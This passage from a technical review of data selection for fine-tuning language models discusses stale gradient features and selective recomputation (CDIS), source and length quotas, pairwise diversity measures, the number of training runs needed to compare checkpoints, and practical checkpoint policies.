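| Features from | Selection at | Length of warmup run | Overlap, stale features only | Overlap, 30% recomputed | Agreement |
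|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40 | Step 80 | 1 epoch | 63.1% | 93.1% | 0.64 |
| Step 40 | Step 120 | 1 epoch | 60.3% | 90.4% | 0.59 |
| Step 80 | Step 120 | 1 epoch | 85.6% | 100% | 0.91 |
| Step 80 | Step 160 | 3 epochs | 73.6% | 99.2% | 0.74 |
| Step 80 | Step 240 | 3 epochs | 70.2% | 98.5% | 0.71 |
| Step 80 | Step 320 | 3 epochs | 68.8% | 98.1% | 0.69 |

For features from step 80, the overlap falls from 85.6% after 40 steps in the one-epoch run to 68.8% after 240 steps in the three-epoch run. The difference in learning rates probably explains part of the drop. The one-epoch run was almost over by step 120, and its learning rate was down to about 9% of its peak. Judging by the sum of the learning rates, the model moved nearly six times as far between steps 80 and 160 of the three-epoch run as it did between steps 80 and 120 of the one-epoch run.

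Features from step 40 recovered 60.3% of the subset 80 steps later, while features from step 80 recovered 73.6% after the same interval. This comparison also mixes the two runs, but here the learning rates were higher for the features that held up better, so it is good evidence that early features go out of date faster. The early drift was much weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, whose features from step 40 still recovered 76.5% of the subset at step 120.

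Image models show a similar pattern. In *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) stored features from earlier training batches so a network could compare new images with many old ones. Features changed drastically at first but became fairly stable within about 3,000 steps, so the researchers trained the network for 1,000 steps before storing any. *Adaptive Cross Batch Normalization for Metric Learning* (2023) warns that even slow drift adds up when features are stored for a long time.

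*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores pretraining examples by their contribution relative to a reference checkpoint. Using the checkpoint at step 140,000 as the reference instead of the final one, at step 143,000, left 97% of the top-scoring 5% of examples unchanged, but much earlier checkpoints gave very different rankings.

Su and colleagues propose recomputing more features when agreement is low. They measured agreement on 14 intervals. In the four with agreement below 0.65, recomputing 30% of the features recovered less than 95% of the subset. In the other ten, agreement was above 0.68 and recovery was at least 98.1%. They also consider a more cautious threshold of 0.75, but this would trigger extra computation on the three longest intervals, where the selection was still almost exact.

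The overall rank correlation would not have revealed the problem, since it stayed above 0.91 between steps 40 and 80 while agreement fell to 0.64. But Su and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and all four failures involve the same model and features from step 40.

The warning can also fail once the cache contains features of different ages. In one test with Llama, Su and colleagues filled the cache at step 40 and recomputed 30% of the features at step 80 and again at step 120, spreading the work over groups of examples. The subset they then selected with quotas at step 120 had a 55% overlap with the subset chosen from fresh features. This was slightly lower than the 57% from never recomputing anything, yet agreement was 0.865, well above every threshold. The overlap was probably low because one line can't correct scores from features of several ages. When they instead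 recomputed a small random sample from each age group and fitted a separate line to each, the overlap rose to 88%.

### Why the highest scores made a poor training set

With the GSM8K target, selecting the examples with the highest fresh scores took all 1,000 from GSM8K and none from Dolly, in all three samples of the pool. Most of the selected prompts were also similar in length, at about 30 to 70 words. Su and colleagues then repeated the selection with quotas, taking 500 examples from each source and dividing each 500 equally among four bands of prompt length. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B after training on each subset, averaged over the three samples. ASDiv is another set of school mathematics problems.

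| Selection | GSM8K | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, all features recomputed | 26.3 | 16.3 |
| Random | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Random, with the prompt lengths of the highest-scoring subset | 32.3 | 17.0 |
| CDIS with quotas, 30% recomputed | 51.0 | 31.9 |
| Quotas, all features recomputed | 55.3 | 33.9 |

Selecting by score alone did much worse than random choice even with fully up-to-date scores, so fresher features wouldn't have helped. With quotas, CDIS beat random choice by 12.2 points. It scored 4.3 points below full recomputation, which is about the standard deviation across retraining runs on the same subset.

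Balancing the sources doesn't fully explain why the quotas work, since a random subset is also about half GSM8K and half Dolly. On 200 GSM8K questions, with one run each, length quotas alone scored 10.0, source quotas alone 41.0 and both together 65.5. Raising the share of GSM8K examples to 70% lowered the score to 40.0.

Surprisingly, more mathematics examples made the model worse at mathematics. Su and colleagues note that all their scores are below published results for the base model, which they attribute to training on chat-formatted examples and to a strict test that requires an exact match within 256 tokens. Some of the benefit of diversity here may therefore come from preserving the model's ability to answer in the expected form, rather than from teaching it more mathematics.

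The subsets selected with Qwen3-4B also didn't transfer well to Mistral-7B, which scored 39.7 on GSM8K after training on the full-recomputation subset and 39.6 after training on the CDIS subset, compared with 42.7 after training on a random subset. Because the first two scores are nearly equal, reusing features doesn't seem to have done any extra harm.

### Spreading the work over groups

Quotas change which candidates CDIS needs to recompute. Each of the eight combinations of source and length has its own cut-off, and a Dolly example near its group's cut-off may rank low in the whole pool. With a GSM8K target, recomputing the top 30% overall therefore updates mostly math problems and leaves the Dolly half with stale scores.

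| Which features CDIS recomputes | Overlap with the quota subset, GSM8K target | MMLU target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72–83% | 70–73% |
| Top 30% of the whole pool | 86–94% | 77–82% |
| Top 30% of each group | 99–100% | 92–98% |

When CDIS recomputed the top of the whole pool, every example it missed came from the lower-scoring source, which was Dolly for the GSM8K target and GSM8K for the MMLU target. The proof applies to each group separately, so recomputing within each group recovers most of the missed examples with the same number of gradients. All the CDIS accuracy figures above come from recomputing the top of the whole pool, so it isn't known whether the better overlap would improve the trained model.

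For pools without source labels, Su and colleagues grouped the stored step-80 features into eight clusters with k-means, a step that does use similarity among candidates. The clusters separated the two sources almost completely, with 99.8% purity. They then selected 517 GSM8K examples and 483 Dolly examples, using quotas proportional to cluster size.

On the first pool sample, the cluster quotas scored 57.9 on GSM8K with all features recomputed and 46.8 with 30% recomputed, compared with 52.9 for random selection. Equal quotas for every cluster scored 35.0 and 40.6, respectively. These are single runs, but they don't suggest that gradient clusters can reliably replace source labels.

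High purity is also fairly easy to achieve here, because mathematics problems and general instructions differ in wording, format and length, so almost any feature should separate them. A harder test would check whether the old clusters still separate examples from a single source, such as different kinds of mathematics problem. Su and colleagues didn't cluster the features again at step 120, so their results don't show how much the similarities among candidates had changed.

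### What to recompute for a pairwise measure

CDIS can skip low-ranked candidates because each candidate's relevance score doesn't depend on the other candidates. A pairwise diversity measure doesn't allow this, because a candidate's value depends on which others are in the subset. Suppose A, B and C have fixed relevance scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50. The method chooses the pair with the highest total relevance after subtracting 0.3 times the cosine between the two candidates.

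| Pair | Cosine, old | Value, old | Cosine, new | Value, new | Value after recomputing only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | **1.29** | 0.9 | 1.08 | **1.08** |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.1 | **1.17** | 0.93 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The best pair in each case is in bold. With the old features, the method picks A and B. At the new checkpoint, A and B are nearly redundant, and the best pair is A and C. If the method recomputes the two most relevant candidates and keeps the old cosines for the other pairs, it still picks A and B, because the old cosine between A and C doesn't reflect that C has moved away from A. The warning sign would show perfect agreement, since none of the relevance scores changed.

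If 30% of the candidates are recomputed, only 9% of the pairs in the similarity matrix have two fresh features, while 42% have one fresh and one stale, and 49% have two stale. Comparing a fresh feature with a stale one can hide redundancy. If two candidates are exact duplicates, and each has a cosine of 0.9 with its own earlier feature, updating only one of them makes their cosine 0.9 instead of 1. Comparing features from the same checkpoint is safer, but it requires keeping the old version of each recomputed feature as well as the new one.

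How much an error matters depends on the diversity measure. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) uses a determinant to choose a subset S, maximising

λ Σ log qᵢ + (1 − λ) log det K_S,

where qᵢ is an example's quality, λ sets the balance and K_S is the part of the similarity matrix for the subset. For two examples with cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c². A change in c from 0.990 to 0.999 lowers its logarithm by 2.3, but an equal change from 0.500 to 0.509 lowers it by only 0.012. Features of near-duplicates therefore need to be the most accurate, whatever their relevance.

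Recomputing features for only the top-ranked candidates would leave most of a coverage score out of date, because candidates that will never be in the subset still affect it. GRACE uses this kind of score, as does facility location, one of the methods compared in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025).

GRACE itself spreads its updates over the whole pool. Tang and colleagues link each candidate to its nearest neighbours by hidden state and give it a priority of

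(steps since its last update) × |its difficulty − its neighbours' average difficulty|.

The method recomputes the highest-priority candidates but skips neighbours of those already picked, so that the updates aren't concentrated in one dense region. It then estimates new values for similar candidates nearby. If the hidden states have moved enough, each estimate is half the candidate's old hidden state and half the average of its most similar neighbours. This suits difficulty scores better than diversity. If a candidate has only one such neighbour, the update halves the distance between them even when neither has really moved, which makes the pair look more redundant than it is.

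*A Fresh Take on Stale Embeddings* (2024) describes an alternative for text search, which trains a small network to convert old embeddings into estimates of the current ones. This reduced the compute needed for new embeddings by a factor of 4 to 80. For data selection, one could train a similar network on the recomputed candidates and apply it to the rest. The network would correct whole features, whereas the line in CDIS corrects only one score per candidate. This approach would need testing on gradient features.

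Two of Tang and colleagues' baselines use the same diversity rule, facility location, but one selects data once, using hidden states from after a warmup, and the other reselects before every epoch, using newly extracted hidden states. They also tested a similar pair based on loss. Across the two pairs, reselecting didn't consistently improve results and sometimes made them worse, so even fully recomputed features may not be worth the compute.

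For a pairwise measure, a reasonable set to recompute would include the current subset, the nearest neighbours of its members and a random sample from every cluster. Recomputing the neighbours would reveal new redundancy, and the random sample would give some chance of finding candidates like C. To test this, one could recompute the whole pool once and check how much of the available Vendi score the partly refreshed selection retains.

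## Testing whether the choice of checkpoint affects the trained model

Subsets selected using two different checkpoints can differ considerably and still train equally good models, so low overlap alone doesn't justify the extra compute needed to reach a later checkpoint. Finding out whether the choice matters requires training a model on each subset and comparing the models.

### The procedure

1. Fix the candidate pool, the number of examples to select, the selection rule and the recipe for the final training run. Use the same type of gradient and the same number of checkpoints throughout, so that only the weights that supply the features differ.
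2. Make at least three warmup runs on different random samples of the pool, and save an early and a late checkpoint from each.
3. Select a subset with each checkpoint. Record the overlap between the early and late subsets of each run, and the overlap between different runs at the same step. The second figure shows how much the selection changes for reasons unrelated to the stage of training.
4. Train several models on each subset, with the same list of random seeds for every subset. Test them on questions that played no part in the selection.
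5. Repeat step 4 with several random subsets, and with a subset that the same rule picks using a fixed external embedding.

Random subsets test whether selection helps at all, and the external embedding tests whether the model's own features are needed. One external embedding may not be enough, because the result can depend on which one is used. When Ivison and colleagues selected data for relevance from 5.8 million examples, models trained on data chosen with the GTR embedding averaged 46.4, and those trained on data chosen with the newer NV-Embed-v2 averaged 41.6. How the random subset is drawn can matter too. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, a model trained on examples drawn equally from every source scored 29.0, and one trained on examples drawn uniformly from the whole pool scored 15.1.

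| Overlap of early and late subsets | Trained models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Equal | The checkpoint hardly affects the selection |
| Low | Equal, and better than random | Many examples are interchangeable, so either checkpoint will do |
| Low | Equal, and no better than random | The selection rule doesn't help here, so the test can't rank the checkpoints |
| Low | One clearly better | The checkpoint matters for this rule, pool and budget |
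| High | One clearly better | Chance, or a few examples with a large effect |

If the external embedding does as well as the better checkpoint, there is little reason to compute the model's own features.

Two subsets can share most of their examples and still produce models that score differently. In the CDIS experiments, which selected examples for relevance under quotas, Su and colleagues compared subsets chosen with partly and fully recomputed features. On two of the three pool samples, the subsets shared 93% and 94% of their examples, but the models trained with partial recomputation scored 4.9 and 7.5 points lower on GSM8K, averaged over three training runs each. On the third sample, the overlap was 86% and partial recomputation scored 2.4 points higher in a single run, so a comparison on one pool sample can evidently favor the wrong method.

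### Confounds to check

- **Raw diversity scores from different checkpoints.** Suppose every pair among 1,000 examples has a cosine of 0.1, which gives a Vendi score of 690. If training raises every cosine to 0.3, the score falls to 231, although no example has moved closer to one neighbour than to another. A random subset's score will fall in much the same way. It is safer to divide each score by that of a random subset of the same size at the same checkpoint.

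- **Plain gradients compared with Adam-adjusted ones.** The LESS comparison between downloaded models and warmup runs has this problem. The sign to look for is a general rise in similarity, caused by Adam's running average, that disappears when one recomputes plain gradients at the same checkpoint.

- **More checkpoints as well as later ones.** The gap then shrinks when a single late checkpoint replaces the whole set. Using only one checkpoint roughly halved the lead over the base model in LESS.

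- **A preference for short examples.** A checkpoint can seem better or worse only because it changes how strongly unnormalised gradients favour short responses. The average response lengths of the subsets will differ. When Xia and colleagues selected data for BBH with unnormalised gradients, the chosen examples averaged 19 tokens and the trained model scored 37.4. Normalised gradients chose examples averaging 101 tokens, close to the 105 of a random subset, and the model scored 41.5. Normalisation doesn't guarantee typical lengths, though, since the examples it chose for MMLU averaged only 15 tokens. A random subset with matching lengths is a useful control.

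- **Choosing the checkpoint on the test set.** If four checkpoints are equally good and each gets one training run, the best score will exceed the true average by about one standard deviation. New test questions alone won't correct this, because a lucky training run may do well on those too. The winning subset has to be retrained with new seeds, and its lead will shrink if it was luck.

LESS has a milder version of the last problem. Xia and colleagues used the target examples both to select the data and to decide which epoch of the final run to report, and TyDiQA had only nine such examples. They acknowledged a possible bias but found that it didn't affect the comparisons between methods.

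### How many training runs the test needs

Su and colleagues measured retraining noise by training Qwen3-4B on each of four fixed subsets with three seeds. GSM8K accuracy after training on the same subset varied by up to 8.9 points between seeds, with a pooled standard deviation of 4.25 points.

If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, the number of runs needed for each checkpoint is about

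n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 1.5-point difference, which is the size of many effects in this literature, σ = 4.25 gives

n = 15.7 × (4.25/1.5)² ≈ 126.

Detecting a difference twice as large would take a quarter as many runs. The estimate of σ is rough because it comes from only 12 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2.9 to 8.1, which corresponds to roughly 60 to 460 runs per checkpoint.

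With three runs per checkpoint, which is common, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 9.6 points either way. Finding no significant difference would then be very weak evidence that the choice of checkpoint has no effect.

With σ = 0.5, near the values that LESS reports for Llama-2-7B, the formula gives two runs per checkpoint, which is too few because two runs give a very poor estimate of σ. A t-test, which accounts for this, would detect the difference only about 39% of the time with two runs, 78% with three and 94% with four. LESS also reports a standard deviation of 2.4 for Mistral-7B on TyDiQA, for which the formula gives about 40 runs.

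The LESS figures also reflect differences in the training data, because Xia and colleagues drew a new warmup sample and selected a new subset for each repeat. New data change the course of training, so the figures include some retraining noise, but they omit whatever a different training seed would add, because the optimisation seed stayed the same. The benchmark probably explains part of the gap too, since under the strict CDIS scoring a small change in how a model writes its answers can lower its score by many points.

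Error bars in the same figure can measure different things. For each method other than random choice, Nayak and colleagues trained three models on the same selected subset. For random choice, they drew three subsets and trained one model on each, so only those error bars include differences between subsets.

Su and colleagues also report a confidence interval of 3.0 to 5.5 points for the advantage of full over partial recomputation. They obtained it by resampling the test questions, so it accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not between training runs.

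Using the same seeds for both checkpoints may greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In the CDIS retraining data, the difference between the two subsets from the same pool had a standard deviation of about 3.0 across seeds, half of what independent runs would give. With that standard deviation, about 31 runs per checkpoint would be enough instead of 126. This estimate comes from six pairs of runs, and the two subsets in each pair were nearly identical, so matching seeds may help less when the subsets overlap less.

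Retraining on one subset many times doesn't show what another warmup run would have selected. Suppose the true quality of subsets from different warmup runs has a standard deviation of 3 points, and retraining on the same subset adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.25 points. The average of nine runs then has a standard error of 3.3 points if they all use one subset, and 1.7 points if each uses a different subset. Each additional subset requires its own warmup run and features, so three subsets with three runs each is a reasonable compromise.

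All the comparisons should use the same pool, because results can vary widely between samples. In the CDIS experiments, random selection scored 52.9, 28.2 and 35.5 on three samples of the pool, a far wider spread than retraining alone produced.

### Whether selection beats random choice at all

A test of checkpoints is informative only where data selection improves the trained model, which it often doesn't. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on two large pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and five random draws served as the baseline. The table shows averages over six scores from five benchmarks.

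| Pool and model | Five random draws | LESS (relevance) | DiverseEvol (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0–59.3 | 55.5 | 59.6 |
| OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | 51.6–54.0 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| WildChat, Llama-3-8B | 52.8–54.4 | 53.5 | 52.1 |

None of the six methods consistently beat random choice by more than a point. LESS scored below the worst random draw in three of the four settings. DiverseEvol, which computes similarities from the current model's hidden states, did about as well as random choice.

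The changes made to run these methods at scale weaken the result. LESS used 1,000 random examples from each pool in place of a target task, so it selected examples typical of the pool. DiverseEvol picked all of a round's examples at once to save memory, so near-duplicates could be selected together. Each method also had only one run per setting. The significance tests add little because they seem to pool scores across benchmarks, and these scores range from about 30 to over 80, so a two-point improvement on every benchmark would be hard to detect.

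The experiments support diversity over scoring examples one at a time. Xia, Yu and colleagues added k-means clustering to four methods that rank examples individually, and picked the highest-ranked examples from each cluster. Selection by loss improved by 3.2 points on Qwen2-7B and 4.9 on Llama-3-8B, but all four methods still scored below the average random draw on both models. Random choice already preserves the pool's variety, so a diversity method has to improve on random choice.

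Picking long examples within clusters scored 56.2 and 55.5 with Llama-3-8B on the two pools, higher than any random draw. Selection by length is therefore worth including as a control, especially since it needs no checkpoint.

Later studies suggest that the answer depends on the method, the budget and the task. Ivison and colleagues found that several methods did worse than random selection, and that four of seven methods got worse as the pool grew. But RDS+, which measures relevance with the pretrained model's hidden states, did better than the other methods when selecting 326,000 examples for seven tasks at once. It also beat a human-curated mixture of the same size.

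The RDS+ study also compared methods at equal total compute, which is a stricter test. By its rule of thumb, one forward pass over 5.8 million examples takes as much compute as two epochs of training on about 970,000 examples of similar length. With random selection, that compute can be used to train on more data instead. RDS+ still outperformed random selection by about two points on average, but only when selecting hundreds of thousands of examples or more. A checkpoint that requires more compute should also be tested at equal total compute.

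Nayak and colleagues found that relevance selection usually helped most at small budgets, and that random choice caught up as the budget grew. They also prove an upper bound on how much the subset closest to the target can outperform a random subset of size B. The main term that shrinks as B grows is proportional to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of feature dimensions. With d = 8,192, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces this term by only 0.04%, so it can't explain why random choice caught up much faster in practice, unless the features vary along far fewer dimensions. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models don't have.

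The benefit of selecting examples also depends on how closely the pool matches the target. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), selecting 8,192 examples gave a lower test loss than choosing them at random, but only slightly lower when the pool and the target came from the same source, where a random sample is already relevant.

*H-MSAE* (2026) provides the most direct support for diversity at scale. It selects examples for quality and for coverage of many concepts. Training on 50,000 selected examples from the 939,000 in Tulu 3 gave better results than training on a uniform random selection or the full pool. This held at three model sizes, with larger gains on subjective evaluations than on objective ones. The main results come from single runs, but additional experiments used three training seeds. None of these studies varies the checkpoint while holding everything else fixed.

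A first test of checkpoints is therefore most likely to show an effect with a small budget and a mixed pool. Averaging scores over several benchmarks also reduces noise. The random draws in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points on such averages. With that much variation, about six runs per checkpoint could detect a difference of 1.5 points.

### Which checkpoint to use in practice

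"Tested" in this table means that a study measured the policy against an alternative, although no study followed the full procedure above. "Inferred" means that only indirect evidence supports the policy.

| Situation | Checkpoint policy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient features for relevance to a target | Warm up for 300 to 400 steps, and combine several checkpoints if compute allows | Tested, with confounds |
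| Gradient distances among candidates, with lengths kept | Warm up on about 5% of a large pool | Tested |
| Cosine similarity among candidates | Use the same short warmup, with plain gradients | Inferred |
| Hidden states for relevance, pool of millions | Use the pretrained model | Tested against random choice, not other checkpoints |
| Hidden states for diversity | Start with the pretrained model | Inferred |
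| Comparing the diversity of whole datasets | Use a small chat model as downloaded | Tested |
| One target task, several epochs | Reselect for relevance before each epoch | Tested, with confounds |
| Repeated relevance selection after a warmup | Keep the old features and recompute the top 30%, within each group if there are quotas | Tested |
| Diversity selection during a long run | Check a fixed sample, and reselect if its similarities have changed | Inferred |
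| Large budget, pool similar to the target | Try random choice before paying for a warmup | Tested for relevance, inferred for diversity |
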